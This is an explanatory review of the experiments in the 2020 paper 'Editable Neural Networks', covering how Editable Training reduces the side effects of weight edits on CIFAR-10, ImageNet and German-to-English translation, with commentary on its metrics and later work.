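# The experiments in "Editable Neural Networks" (Sinitsin et al., 2020): image classification and translation

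## What did the paper test, and how did it measure an edit?

Model editing means changing the weights of a trained neural network, the numbers that determine its outputs, to change its answer on a chosen input. The aim is to correct one mistake without changing the network's other answers. This is difficult because in most architectures every prediction depends on all the weights. A change that moves one photograph from "plane" to "bird" also alters, at least slightly, the computation for every other photograph, and some of those alterations can be large enough to cause new mistakes.

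*Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin et al., 2020) described two workarounds that practitioners already used. One is to add examples of the mistake to the original data and retrain the network from scratch, which takes a lot of computation. The other is a lookup table that replaces the network's output on listed inputs. A table is simple, but it fails when the input changes slightly, so the network still gives the old wrong answer for the same object seen from another viewpoint or the same sentence in other words.

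"Editable Neural Networks" proposed a third option, Editable Training, which trains the network before anyone has found a mistake so that a few small weight adjustments can later correct an output with little effect elsewhere. Its authors, Anton Sinitsin, Vsevolod Plokhotnyuk, Dmitriy Pyrkin, Sergei Popov and Artem Babenko, worked at the technology company Yandex and at the Higher School of Economics, a Russian university. They published it at the 2020 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference. They tested the method on two collections of labeled photographs, the small CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet, and on German-to-English translation.

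### The editor and its stopping condition

An editor, in the paper's sense, is a procedure that takes the network's weights, written θ, and a condition that the network should meet, and returns new weights θ′ that meet it. For image classification the condition is l_e ≤ 0, where

l_e(θ) = max log p(y | x, θ) − log p(y_ref | x, θ)

Here x is the image, y_ref is the label that the edit should produce, p(y | x, θ) is the probability that the network assigns to class y, and the maximum is over all classes. So l_e is the log-probability of the network's top class minus that of y_ref. It is positive when another class has a higher probability than y_ref, and it reaches its minimum of zero when y_ref has the highest probability.

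Suppose a network gives an image the probabilities plane 0.7, bird 0.2 and ship 0.1, and the target is bird. Then l_e = ln 0.7 − ln 0.2 = ln 3.5 ≈ 1.25. The editor computes the gradient of l_e, which gives for each weight the direction and rate at which l_e would grow, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ − α∇l_e(θ)

The step size is α. If the first step gave probabilities of 0.5 for plane, 0.4 for bird and 0.1 for ship, the gap would be ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.22 and the editor would take another step. If the second step gave 0.48 for bird, 0.43 for plane and 0.09 for ship, the gap would be zero and the editor would stop. Stopping this early limits the change to the weights, but leaves the target, bird, only slightly ahead and with a probability below one half.

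The editor takes at most k steps, where k is ten in the CIFAR-10 experiments. Other versions of the procedure change how far each weight moves. The RMSProp editor, for example, divides each weight's step by a running measure of its recent gradient size.

Sinitsin and colleagues required an editor to produce the wanted output reliably, to run quickly in modest memory, and to be local, leaving predictions on unrelated inputs unchanged. Plain gradient descent optimizes only for the wanted output, because its loss, l_e, depends on no image other than x.

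### One step of Editable Training

Editable Training brings the other images in by rehearsing edits while the network is still learning. On CIFAR-10, each training step included one rehearsal. The procedure drew an image from the training set, paired it with a class label chosen at random, and ran the editor for up to ten steps. This gave a temporary set of edited weights θ′. The procedure then added up three losses:

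Obj(θ) = L_base(θ) + c_edit · L_edit(θ) + c_loc · L_loc(θ)

L_base is the network's ordinary training loss. For classification, this is cross-entropy, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability.

The loss L_edit = max(0, l_e(θ′)) is the gap that remains after the simulated edit. It is zero if the target label became the model's top prediction within the allowed steps, so minimizing it favors weights from which edits succeed quickly.

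L_loc measures how far the edit moved the network's predictions on other inputs. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. KL divergence is zero when the two sets are identical, and it grows fastest where the edited network gives little probability to a class to which the unedited network gave a high probability. For example, suppose the network gives an unrelated image of a cat probabilities of 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog before the edit, and 0.6 and 0.4 after it. The divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23, even though the predicted label is still "cat".

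The coefficients c_edit and c_loc set how much the two additional terms matter relative to ordinary accuracy. Large values improve edits but reduce accuracy somewhat. With sufficiently small values, the authors saw no such loss in their experiments, which they attributed to most networks having more weights than their task needs.

The last part of the step is the unusual one. The training procedure backpropagates through the simulated edit, which means that it works out how a change in the *starting* weights would have changed the result of editing. For an edit of a single step, θ′ = θ − α∇l_e(θ), and the chain rule gives the gradient of L_edit (while the gap is still open) as

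(I − αH) ∇l_e(θ′)

where I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix of second derivatives of l_e at θ. H describes how the editing gradient itself would differ if the network had started from slightly different weights. An edit of ten steps contributes ten such factors, multiplied together. The procedure then updates θ, throws θ′ away and moves on to the next batch. No rehearsed edit survives in the finished network. What accumulates over training is a set of weights from which the editor's steps tend to work and to disturb little. The same backpropagation also tunes the editor's own settings, such as α.

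All this makes training slower and increases its memory use. Every rehearsal adds up to ten rounds of computing predictions and gradients, and the intermediate results must stay in memory until the computer has backpropagated through them. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), who introduced a rival method for language models in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, identified the higher-order gradients (the H above) and a second copy of the network as two sources of the extra computation and memory use. Editable Training needs the copy when it starts from a finished network, because it must keep comparing the new predictions with the original ones. Sinitsin and colleagues reduced these demands by letting edits change only one group of layers, but training on CIFAR-10 still took about 2.5 times as long as usual.

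### The baseline and the three measures

The paper mainly compares Editable Training with a fine-tuning baseline, which applies the same kind of gradient-step editor to a network that had only ordinary training. If both use a good editor, any difference between them should come from how the networks were trained. For the ordinary network, Sinitsin and colleagues tuned each editor's settings, and the choice of layers it could change, to do as little damage as possible while still succeeding on at least 95% of edits. A badly tuned baseline would have made Editable Training look better than it is. Later papers set up fine-tuning somewhat differently. Mitchell and colleagues, for instance, allowed it up to 100 steps.

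"Editable Neural Networks" evaluates an editor on CIFAR-10 by making 1,000 edits, each starting from the same unedited network. Each edit uses an image from the test set and a label chosen at random from the ten classes. The paper reports three numbers.

- *Drawdown* is the average absolute change in the test error rate caused by one edit. Lower is better.
- *Success rate* is the share of edits in which the target label reached first place within ten steps.
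- *Steps per edit* is the average number of gradient steps the editor took.

Drawdown is easier to judge as a number of images. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a drawdown of one percentage point means a typical edit changed the number of errors by 100. "Editable Neural Networks" measured ImageNet drawdown on 50,000 validation images, where one point is 500. An edit is meant to change the output on a single image, so even a drawdown of a tenth of a point is a side effect much larger than the correction.

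The random labels make the standard test rather different from the situation that motivated the paper. A random label is wrong nine times out of ten, so most of these edits force an error onto the network instead of removing one, often on an image that it had classified correctly. This is arguably a harsher test than real corrections would be, since turning a clear picture of a truck into a "frog" probably requires a larger change to the network than moving a doubtful case to its second-ranked class. Random labels also make the test slightly easier in one respect. If the labels were drawn uniformly, as the paper describes, then in about one edit in ten the requested label was the one the network already gave, and the editor would have stopped at once with no damage. Both effects apply to the baseline as well as to Editable Training, so they matter more for the absolute figures than for the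 comparison.

None of the three measures tests whether a correction carries over to similar inputs. This is a notable omission, because "Editable Neural Networks" objects to lookup tables on the grounds that they do not generalize. The paper tests generalization in one separate ImageNet experiment. Mitchell and colleagues made it part of their main measure, counting an edit to a question-answering model as fully successful only if the model also gave the new answer to rephrasings of the question.

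### Changed predictions and net error

"Editable Neural Networks" defines locality for classifiers by how often the edited and unedited networks disagree on a set of control inputs, which an ideal editor would minimize. The experiments instead measure drawdown, which compares only the two networks' error rates, and an error rate can stay the same even when many predictions change.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on replacing an old version of a classifier with a new one, uses "negative flip" for an image that goes from right to wrong and "positive flip" for one that goes from wrong to right. These terms are also useful for describing edits. If an edit on CIFAR-10 causes 150 negative flips and 50 positive flips, and moves another 30 images from one wrong class to another, it changes 230 predictions, or 2.3% of the test set. The number of errors rises by 100, so the edit's contribution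 to drawdown is one percentage point. If there were 150 flips in each direction, the contribution would be zero.

Drawdown is therefore a lower limit on the share of changed predictions. It can fall further below the true share when the network starts with more errors, since only a wrong answer can become right. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network misclassified 6.3% of the test images, so at most 630 predictions could flip from wrong to right. The smaller of the two ImageNet networks started with an error rate of about 31%, or some 15,500 images, so corrections could offset far more new errors. The paper does not report flips in either case.

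The distinction can matter a good deal to someone who relies on the network. If the network starts misclassifying a customer's images, that customer doesn't benefit from positive flips on other people's images. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that model updates in general can lower the overall error rate and still introduce errors that disrupt the systems built on the model.

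*Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (Ropinski and Kranz, 2026) reports both the share of predictions that changed and the change in accuracy after language models edited image classifiers by writing new weight values directly, without gradient steps. In one setting, the edit had to move a bird species to the other class of a two-class dataset, Waterbirds. When Claude Opus 5.5 edited an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, a common image network, 10.1% of the predictions on other species flipped, while test accuracy fell by 5.1 points. With only two classes, every flip either creates an error or removes one, so these figures imply roughly three new errors for each one removed. This ratio is approximate because the accuracy figure also includes the relabeled species, a small part of the test set. It also does not transfer to the 2020 paper, which used a different kind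 of editor, but the result shows that the net change in error can be only about half the share of predictions that changed.

The L_loc term in Editable Training does not have this weakness, since it penalizes any shift in the predicted probabilities, whether or not the new answer is right. In this respect, the training objective is closer to the stated aim than the reported measure is. In later work, Mitchell and colleagues still defined drawdown as lost performance, meaning a fall in accuracy or, for text generation, a rise in perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text). *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022) redefined it for question answering and fact-checking as the share of unrelated inputs on which the edited and unedited models disagree. This is very close to the definition of locality that Sinitsin and colleagues started from.

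## How much less damage did edits do on CIFAR-10?

On CIFAR-10, Editable Training roughly halved the side effects of an edit. With the best editor that Sinitsin and colleagues found, the average edit changed the number of errors on the 10,000 test images by 177 in an ordinarily trained network and by 86 in one that had Editable Training. The ordinary network's figure rises to 380 with plain gradient descent and falls to 124 if its editor also protects the most important weights.

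All the networks used the ResNet-18 design. Each result is an average over 1,000 edits to random labels, about 100 of which probably matched the class the network already predicted. Those edits would change nothing, so if the averages include them, the average damage from the other 900 is about a ninth higher than reported (for example, 1.97 percentage points instead of 1.77).

### The choice of editor

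Sinitsin and colleagues first compared six editors on the ordinary network, without Editable Training. Plain gradient descent had a drawdown of 3.8 points. Dividing its steps by the overall size of the first gradient lowered this to 2.81. Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, lowered it to 2.42, but took 5.6 steps per edit and succeeded only 96% of the time. The two best editors were RProp, at 1.99, and RMSProp, at 1.77, which both succeeded on every edit in about three steps.

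RProp moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only to decide the direction. RMSProp's first step is nearly the same, because its running average of a weight's gradient size is then just the size of the current gradient, so every weight moves by about α. Under plain gradient descent, a weight whose gradient is a hundred times larger moves a hundred times farther. The authors observed that the more even updates improved locality, but they did not establish why. The weights with the largest gradients for one image may also matter a lot to many others, in which case spreading the change more evenly across the weights would help.

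Sinitsin and colleagues reported a drawdown of 19.4 points for Adam, a popular optimizer that combines momentum with RMSProp's scaling. That is about five times the drawdown of gradient descent, yet they wrote that Momentum and Adam both showed "smaller gains" over gradient descent than RProp and RMSProp did. The description fits Momentum but not Adam. The same number appears in the conference version and in a revision of July 2020. A misplaced decimal point would not fully explain it, since 1.94 would put Adam slightly ahead of RProp, which also contradicts the description. Sinitsin and colleagues blamed the momentum term, which has little time to accumulate useful information when an edit takes only a few steps. They had required Adam to use at least a little momentum, because otherwise their tuning removed it and turned Adam into RMSProp. But a small amount of momentum shouldn't make such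 a large difference, so the figure deserves some caution. The later comparisons don't depend on it because they use only gradient descent and RMSProp.

### The choice of layers

ResNet-18 has an initial layer, four chains of layers and a final layer that turns the result into class scores. Sinitsin and colleagues let the editor change either the whole network or one chain at a time, with these effects on drawdown in the ordinary network:

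| Layers the editor could change | Gradient descent | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 3.8% | 2.29% |
| Chain 1 | 18.3% | 22.8% |
| Chain 2 | 7.7% | 1.85% |
| Chain 3 | 5.3% | 1.77% |
| Chain 4 | 4.76% | 1.99% |

Chain 1 was by far the worst place to make an edit. The early layers of an image network typically detect simple shapes and colors, and all later layers rely on their output, so a change there affects how the network processes nearly every image. From Chain 2 onward, the choice of where to edit mattered much less for RMSProp. Gradient descent did best when it edited the whole network, so the best layers to edit also depend on the editor.

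Changing the early layers can help in other settings, however. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) adapted a CIFAR-10 network to corrupted images, such as noisy ones, using a small number of labeled examples. Tuning only the first block of layers beat tuning the whole network by almost 3% on average. When they swapped the labels of whole classes, the last layer was best to tune. In both cases the desired change applied to all the new images, whereas an edit should affect only one. Sinitsin and colleagues did not report edits to the final layer alone, so it is unclear whether editing that layer would have worked better than editing Chain 3.

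### The rival methods

The paper also compares Editable Training with three other ways to correct a network.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to the weights that matter most to what the network has already learned. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced it for networks that learn one task after another. The penalty, which the editor adds to its ordinary loss, is

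(λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²

Here θ_i* is the old value of weight i, F_i estimates how much the earlier performance depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls the weights back toward their old values, and pulls harder on the important ones. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that penalizing all weights equally constrained a network too much for it to learn a new task. EWC's practical advantage for editing is that it works on a finished network without retraining.

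Deep k-nearest neighbors (DkNN) is a classifier that Papernot and McDaniel (2018) designed mainly to give better confidence estimates and explanations. It compares the network's internal representation of an image with those of the training images, and bases its prediction on the labels of the k closest ones. Sinitsin and colleagues edited it by changing the labels of those neighbors until the prediction changed, without changing the weights.

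The condition-vector variant (CNP) borrows from *Conditional Neural Processes* (Garnelo, Rosenbaum et al., 2018), in which networks learn to compress a set of examples into one vector and use it in later predictions. In the editing version, a small additional network produces a vector from the image to be corrected and the desired label, and the main network adds this vector to its Chain 3 activations for every later input. When the vector is zero, the main network behaves like an ordinary ResNet-18. Sinitsin et al. trained this variant with the same L_edit and L_loc terms, so it is another form of Editable Training that makes the correction differently.

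The table gives the main results. "Ordinary" and "Editable" refer to how the model was trained, and c_loc is the weight of the locality term in the training objective.

| Method | Drawdown | Test error before edits | Steps per edit | Success rate | Layers edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, gradient descent | 3.8% | 6.3% | 3.54 | 98.8% | All |
| Ordinary, RMSProp | 1.77% | 6.3% | 3.11 | 100% | Chain 3 |
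| Ordinary, gradient descent + EWC | 1.92% | 6.3% | 3.88 | 100% | Chain 3 |
| Ordinary, RMSProp + EWC | 1.24% | 6.3% | 4.03 | 98.1% | Chain 3 |
| DkNN, k = 10 | 1.76% | 6.36% | – | 100% | None |
| DkNN, k = 100 | 1.05% | 7.04% | – | 100% | None |
| Editable, CNP | 1.06% | 6.33% | – | 98.9% | Chain 3 |
| Editable, gradient descent, c_loc = 0.01 | 1.42% | 6.34% | 3.39 | 100% | All |
| Editable, gradient descent, c_loc = 0.01 | 1.44% | 6.28% | 2.82 | 100% | Chain 3 |
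| Editable, RMSProp, c_loc = 0.01 | 0.86% | 6.31% | 4.13 | 100% | Chain 3 |
| Editable, RMSProp, c_loc = 0.1 | 0.65% | 7.19% | 4.76 | 100% | Chain 3 |

### Where the gain came from

Drawdown fell from 3.8% in the first row to 0.86% in the best result without a loss of accuracy, a cut of 77%. Two changes unrelated to Editable Training account for 2.03 points of this 2.94-point drop. On the ordinary network, RMSProp alone reduced drawdown from 3.8% to 2.29%, and limiting RMSProp to Chain 3 reduced it to 1.77%.

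This split depends on the order of the changes. If Editable Training comes first, with gradient descent still editing all the layers, drawdown falls from 3.8% to 1.42%, and the better editor then removes only another 0.56 points. The two improvements overlap because each prevents some of the damage the other would prevent, so Editable Training helps most when the editor is crude.

For someone deciding whether to use the method, the relevant comparison is with the best available editor for an ordinary network. Switching to a better editor takes almost no effort, while Editable Training has to happen before the mistake appears. Editable Training cut drawdown to 0.86%, from 1.77% with RMSProp on Chain 3 (a reduction of about half) and from 1.24% with RMSProp and EWC (about 31%). Adding EWC thus achieved more than half of the improvement without any retraining.

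However, EWC failed to make 19 of the 1,000 edits within ten steps, and the average edit took about one step more than with RMSProp alone. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025), a replication of the original EWC work, found a similar pattern outside editing: the penalty reduced forgetting considerably but made learning new tasks slightly less efficient. Sinitsin and colleagues did not report combining EWC with Editable Training, so it is unclear whether their benefits would add up.

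The smaller differences in the table also need caution, because the paper gives no error bars for the CIFAR-10 results and does not mention repeating the training with different random starting weights. The halving from 1.77% to 0.86% is probably too large to be explained by variation between training runs. The 0.2-point difference between the best gradient-based editor and CNP, which the authors described as almost as effective and simpler to implement, is less certain.

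The benefit of Editable Training was almost entirely in locality. It had little room to improve the success rate, which was already 98.8% with plain gradient descent and 100% with RMSProp. Edits with RMSProp became slower, rising from an average of 3.11 steps to 4.13. This is not very surprising, because L_edit is no lower for an edit that succeeds in three steps than for one that succeeds in four.

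Even the improved figure is substantial. The editable network started with 631 errors, and the average edit changed that number by 86. If nearly all of these changes were increases, which seems likely but the paper does not report, the average edit raised the number of errors by about 14%, compared with 28% for the ordinary network with RMSProp.

### The price in accuracy and training time

Raising c_loc from 0.01 to 0.1 put more weight on locality during training. Drawdown fell further, from 0.86% to 0.65%, which is 21 fewer mistakes per edit. But the error rate before any edit rose from 6.31% to 7.19%, which is 88 more mistakes.

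That makes the larger coefficient a poor choice for a network that needs only one or two corrections. If every drawdown is an increase in errors, the total after one edit is about 717 errors with the smaller coefficient and 784 with the larger one. If the damage from successive edits simply added up, the larger coefficient would give fewer total errors from the fifth edit onward. The CIFAR-10 experiments do not test that assumption, since every edit started from the same unedited network. Raising k from 10 to 100 in DkNN produced a similar trade-off, lowering drawdown from 1.76% to 1.05% but raising the error rate from 6.36% to 7.04%.

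With c_loc at 0.01, by contrast, the error rate stayed between 6.28% and 6.34%, almost the same as the ordinary network's. This supports the authors' view that a network can become easier to edit without losing accuracy. But they reported only two values of c_loc, so the results do not show how high it can go before accuracy falls.

The other drawback is that training takes 2.5 times as long, even with edits limited to Chain 3. This limit saves time because training does not have to compute the effects of changing the other layers during each simulated edit. With gradient descent, it raised drawdown only slightly, from 1.42% for the whole network to 1.44%. The extra training time is acceptable for a small network like this one, but it is a more serious drawback when training takes weeks, especially since EWC offers part of the benefit without it.

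### Which images do edits disturb?

Sinitsin and colleagues also found that edits to the ordinary network did the most harm to images from the edited image's original class. For example, editing the network to label one truck as a frog would mainly harm its classification of other trucks. This is plausible because the editor has to weaken the network's response to truck-like features, which other trucks share.

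To compare the two kinds of training, the authors made 4,500 edits and described each one by a list of 10,000 numbers. Each number was the KL divergence between the predictions for one test image before and after the edit. They plotted the lists as points on a plane using t-SNE, which places similar lists close together. In the ordinary network, edits to images of the same original class formed groups, so they had similar side effects. In the editable network, the groups depended on both the original class and the target class, and many of them merged in the middle of the plot.

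Sinitsin et al. also measured how many independent patterns account for the variation among these lists. They took the result as evidence that Editable Training makes fuller use of the network's capacity. This evidence is rather indirect, since the lists describe the effects of edits, and we can infer only a little from them about how the network represents images.

Sinitsin and colleagues hypothesized from the mixed groups and the lower drawdown that Editable Training teaches a network to represent images so that an edit does less harm to other images of the same original class. The plot fits this explanation but does not test it directly, because it shows which edits have similar effects, not how much they damage each class. Comparing drawdown by class for both networks would be a better test, but the paper gives that breakdown only for the ordinary network.

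## Did the gains carry over to ImageNet and to translation?

On ImageNet, Editable Training cut drawdown by about 80% in one network and 43% in another, compared with a similarly fine-tuned control, but only when edits changed a layer that Sinitsin and colleagues had added to hold the edits. Edits to Chain 3, which had worked best on CIFAR-10, did almost as much damage as before. In German-to-English translation, Editable Training roughly halved the average loss of quality from an edit.

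### Fine-tuning a finished network

The CIFAR-10 networks were trained with Editable Training from the start. Many practical models take weeks to train on very large datasets, and Sinitsin and colleagues thought retraining such a model just to make it easier to edit might be impractical. For ImageNet, they therefore fine-tuned two publicly available, fully trained networks: ResNet-18, the design they had used on CIFAR-10, and DenseNet-169, a deeper network with a lower error rate.

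The fine-tuning kept the L_edit and L_loc terms but changed L_base from the ordinary training loss to the KL divergence between the original network's predictions and the fine-tuned copy's. This penalized the copy for predicting differently from the original, which suits someone who is satisfied with a network and only wants to make it easier to correct.

Training a copy of DenseNet-169 to imitate the original lowered the error rate from about 25.5% to 24.33%, even without the editing terms. "Editable Neural Networks" attributes this to self-distillation, in which a network that learns to imitate another of the same design becomes slightly more accurate than the one it imitates. The same extra training might also make a network easier to edit, so the experiments included further copies fine-tuned on the KL term alone. The difference between this distillation control and the editable network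 shows what the editing terms contribute.

"Editable Neural Networks" also tests edits in two places, Chain 3 and an extra layer inserted after the last convolutional layer, close to the network's output. The extra layer is a small block that passes the image's features through 4,096 units, a nonlinear function and another 1,024 units, then adds the result to its input. Editing this block leaves all the earlier image processing unchanged.

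In the pre-trained networks, the extra layer had random weights. These weights barely affected the error rate, so the layer probably contributed very little until an edit changed it. In the distillation control and the editable networks, fine-tuning also trained the extra layer, at 100 times the learning rate of the existing layers.

### The results on ImageNet

Each row of the table averages 1,000 edits to random labels, all made with RMSProp. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so only about one random label in a thousand would match the network's existing prediction, compared with about one in ten on CIFAR-10.

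| Network | Training | Layers edited | Drawdown | Error before edits | Steps per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Pre-trained | Chain 3 | 3.89% | 30.95% | 3.58 |
| ResNet-18 | Editable | Chain 3 | 3.78% | 30.53% | 3.62 |
| ResNet-18 | Pre-trained | Extra layer | 9.18% | 30.95% | 4.27 |
| ResNet-18 | Distillation control | Extra layer | 2.80% | 30.75% | 2.63 |
| ResNet-18 | Editable | Extra layer | 0.57% | 30.61% | 3.39 |
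| DenseNet-169 | Pre-trained | Chain 3 | 5.20% | 25.49% | 2.55 |
| DenseNet-169 | Editable | Chain 3 | 4.47% | 24.32% | 2.56 |
| DenseNet-169 | Pre-trained | Extra layer | 9.05% | 25.47% | 3.87 |
| DenseNet-169 | Distillation control | Extra layer | 1.67% | 24.33% | 2.82 |
| DenseNet-169 | Editable | Extra layer | 0.96% | 24.38% | 2.97 |

When edits changed Chain 3, Editable Training reduced drawdown by only 3% in ResNet-18 and 14% in DenseNet-169. On CIFAR-10, it had halved drawdown for the same kind of edit. Even the small ImageNet gains may not come from the editing terms, because the paper has no distillation control for Chain 3.

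Sinitsin and colleagues did not explain the difference. Fine-tuning may have changed the existing layers too little, since the learning rate was low and L_base held the network close to its original behavior. Training from scratch leaves much more freedom to arrange the weights to suit later edits. The difference could also come from ImageNet having a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10, and the experiments do not test these explanations separately.

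The extra layer gave much better results, but only after some training. With random weights, it was the worst place to edit, and the average edit changed the number of errors on the 50,000 validation images by more than 4,500. Distillation alone reduced this to 1,400 in ResNet-18 and 835 in DenseNet-169. Editable Training reduced it further, to 285 in ResNet-18 (about 80% lower than with distillation alone) and 480 in DenseNet-169 (about 43% lower).

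The gain looks larger compared with Chain 3, the better place to edit a network that has had no fine-tuning. Drawdown fell by more than 80% in both networks, from 3.89% to 0.57% in ResNet-18 and from 5.20% to 0.96% in DenseNet-169. However, much of this came from adding a layer and training it by distillation, which accounts for 1.09 points of the 3.32-point drop in ResNet-18 and 3.53 of the 4.24 points in DenseNet-169. The editing terms produced only about a sixth of the improvement in DenseNet-169, the deeper network.

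Without the control, readers could easily have credited all of the gain to Editable Training. The control also suggests that someone with a network like DenseNet-169 could take the simpler option of adding a layer and distilling the network without the rehearsed edits. The paper does not report how long distillation took, so it is hard to say how much computation this would save.

Editable Training barely affected accuracy. Compared with the control, its error rate was 0.14 percentage points lower in ResNet-18 and 0.05 points (25 images) higher in DenseNet-169. Nearly every edit succeeded with or without it (99.8% or 100% in every row), so the benefit was again in locality. With Editable Training, edits to the extra layer took slightly more steps than in the control.

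Fine-tuning took less than 48 hours on a single GeForce 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, and each edit took less than 150 milliseconds. The method is far more practical than it appeared from the CIFAR-10 experiments, because the owner of a trained network can make it editable within two days without repeating the original training.

"Editable Neural Networks" does not report results for elastic weight consolidation on ImageNet, although the method had done well on CIFAR-10. It might have narrowed the gap there too, especially combined with the distilled extra layer.

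### Correcting real mistakes

Real corrections rarely resemble random labels, so Sinitsin and colleagues ran another test with photographs that networks actually misclassify. For each one, they edited the network to predict the correct label.

The photographs came from *Natural Adversarial Examples*, for which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected 7,500 unaltered pictures that are easy for people and hard for classifiers. They downloaded images from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr and discarded any that ResNet-50 networks classified correctly or gave more than a 15% probability of belonging to the correct class. They then limited how often the same misclassification could appear and picked clear pictures by hand. These steps reduced the dragonfly images from 81,413 to 80. They estimated human accuracy on the final collection at about 90%.

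The pre-trained ResNet-18 classified fewer than 1% of these photographs correctly, but the right answer was usually among its 100 most probable classes out of 1,000. A random label would be in the top 100 only a tenth of the time. So a realistic correction usually has to raise the probability of a class that the network already ranks fairly high, whereas training on random labels mostly involves raising the probability of classes that it ranks lower.

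Sinitsin and colleagues addressed this mismatch with rank matching. For each difficult photograph, they ranked the classes by the probability the network gave them and recorded the rank of the correct class. During Editable Training, they used ordinary ImageNet images but chose target labels so that their ranks followed the distribution of those recorded ranks. If the rank drawn for an image were 12, for example, they would rehearse an edit meant to move the network's twelfth choice into first place. The target would still usually be wrong for that image, but the size of the change would resemble that of a real correction.

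They also trained a version on 6,500 of the difficult photographs themselves, keeping the other 1,000 for the test. The results below are for ResNet-18, and every edit succeeded.

| Training | Drawdown | Average change in errors (of 50,000 images) | Steps per edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 4.54% | 2,270 | 3.82 |
| Distillation control | 1.62% | 810 | 2.19 |
| Editable, random targets | 0.314% | 157 | 2.59 |
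| Editable, rank-matched targets | 0.146% | 73 | 2.15 |
| Editable, trained on difficult photographs | 0.167% | 84 | 2.24 |

With random targets, Editable Training reduced drawdown by 81% compared with the distillation control, about the same as in the earlier test. Rank matching halved the remaining drawdown, bringing the total reduction to 91%. This is the strongest result in the paper, because the edits are real corrections and the comparison includes the control. Before any edit, all three versions had error rates within about 0.1 points of the control's.

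Drawdown was also lower when the edits used correct labels instead of random ones. It fell from 2.80% to 1.62% in the distillation control and from 0.57% to 0.314% in the network trained on random targets. This supports the idea that random labels make the standard test harsher than real use. The comparison is approximate because the two tests used different images for the edits and the networks' starting error rates did not match exactly.

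The authors were surprised that training on real difficult photographs was no better than rank matching. The two differ by only about ten images per edit, and the paper gives no error bars, so they are best treated as equal. A likely reason is that rank matching can practice edits on ImageNet's more than one million training images, which offer more variety than a set of 6,500. Practitioners may therefore need only a record of how far down the list the right answers tend to be, rather than a large collection of mistakes to train on.

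These photographs are no longer difficult for the strongest classifiers. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports 92.6% accuracy for its largest model, which matches images to class names without training on ImageNet's labels. *IronViT* (2026) lists 90.24% for a smaller model of the same family. The 2020 results remain valid for ResNet-18, which misclassified the photographs, but a similar test of a current model would need a new set of images that it misclassifies.

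### Similar images and repeated edits

To test whether corrections carry over to similar images, Sinitsin and colleagues paired each of the 1,000 difficult photographs with the most similar image in the ImageNet test set. They measured similarity using the internal representations of another network, InceptionV3. They edited the classifier using five altered versions of the photograph, then checked how often it gave the new label to five altered versions of the similar image. It did so 86.7% of the time after training with random targets and 85.9% after rank matching.

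These numbers are hard to interpret. "Editable Neural Networks" gives no figure for the pre-trained network or the distillation control, so the test does not show whether Editable Training helps corrections generalize. The paper also does not report how often the network gave the similar image that label before the edit.

More fundamentally, the test does not check whether the similar image *should* have received the new label. Hendrycks and colleagues describe pictures of a swimming alligator that classifiers labeled as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. If InceptionV3 made a similar confusion, the closest match to the alligator might be a photograph of a real cliff. If the edited network then called this cliff an alligator, the result would count as a success, even though the edit had caused a new mistake. A high score could therefore reflect good generalization, poor locality or a mixture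 of both. The low drawdown in the main test suggests that such errors did not spread widely, but one would expect them among the similar images in particular.

Sinitsin and colleagues also tested edits made one after another, without returning to the original network each time. They plotted the error rate over sequences of up to 25 edits for the pre-trained ResNet-18 and the rank-matched version, with a shaded band showing the variation over ten runs. They concluded that the method can handle sequential edits, although training had included only single edits. They reported the result only as a graph, which leaves out the distillation control.

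This test was necessary because the damage from a single edit doesn't reliably predict the damage from many, at least when the single edit does a lot of damage. If the damage simply added up and every change were an increase in errors, 25 edits would raise the rank-matched network's error rate by 3.65 points. The same sum for the pre-trained network is 113 points, which is impossible. Twenty-five edits is a small number for a system in regular use, and other researchers later tried many more at once.

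### German-to-English translation

The final experiment used text instead of images. Sinitsin and colleagues trained a Transformer, the type of network behind most modern language models, on the German-to-English part of IWSLT 2014, a standard translation dataset. One case they cite as motivation is a Facebook translation that turned "good morning" into "attack them" and led to an arrest.

Translation requires a different test of success, because a model can produce an enormous number of possible sentences and no program can compare them all. The authors compared the target translation with a list of alternatives:

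l_e(θ) = max log p(y_i | s, θ) − log p(y_0 | s, θ)

Here s is the German sentence, y_0 is the target translation and the maximum is over the alternatives y_i. The log-probability of a translation is the sum of the log-probabilities of its successive pieces, each a word or part of a word. If the best alternative has a log-probability of −6 and the target has −9, the gap is 3, and the editor changes the weights until the target is at least as probable as the best alternative. The alternatives were 32 highly probable translations that an ordinarily trained Transformer produced for the same sentence.

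The locality term was the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the edit, averaged over the positions in the translation. The editor was again RMSProp, and it could change only the last layer of the decoder, the part of the model that generates the English text.

| Training | Step size α | BLEU before edits | BLEU drawdown | Success rate | Steps per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
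| Ordinary | 0.001 | 34.77 | 0.76 | 100% | 2.35 |
| Editable | 0.001 | 34.80 | 0.35 | 100% | 3.07 |
| Editable | 0.0003 | 34.81 | 0.17 | 100% | 5.5 |

At the same step size, Editable Training reduced the BLEU drawdown by 54%, from 0.76 to 0.35, with no loss of translation quality before the edit. An edit lowered the ordinary model's BLEU score by about 2% and the editable model's by about 1%. The reduction in drawdown is similar to the one on CIFAR-10, which is encouraging given how different the tasks are.

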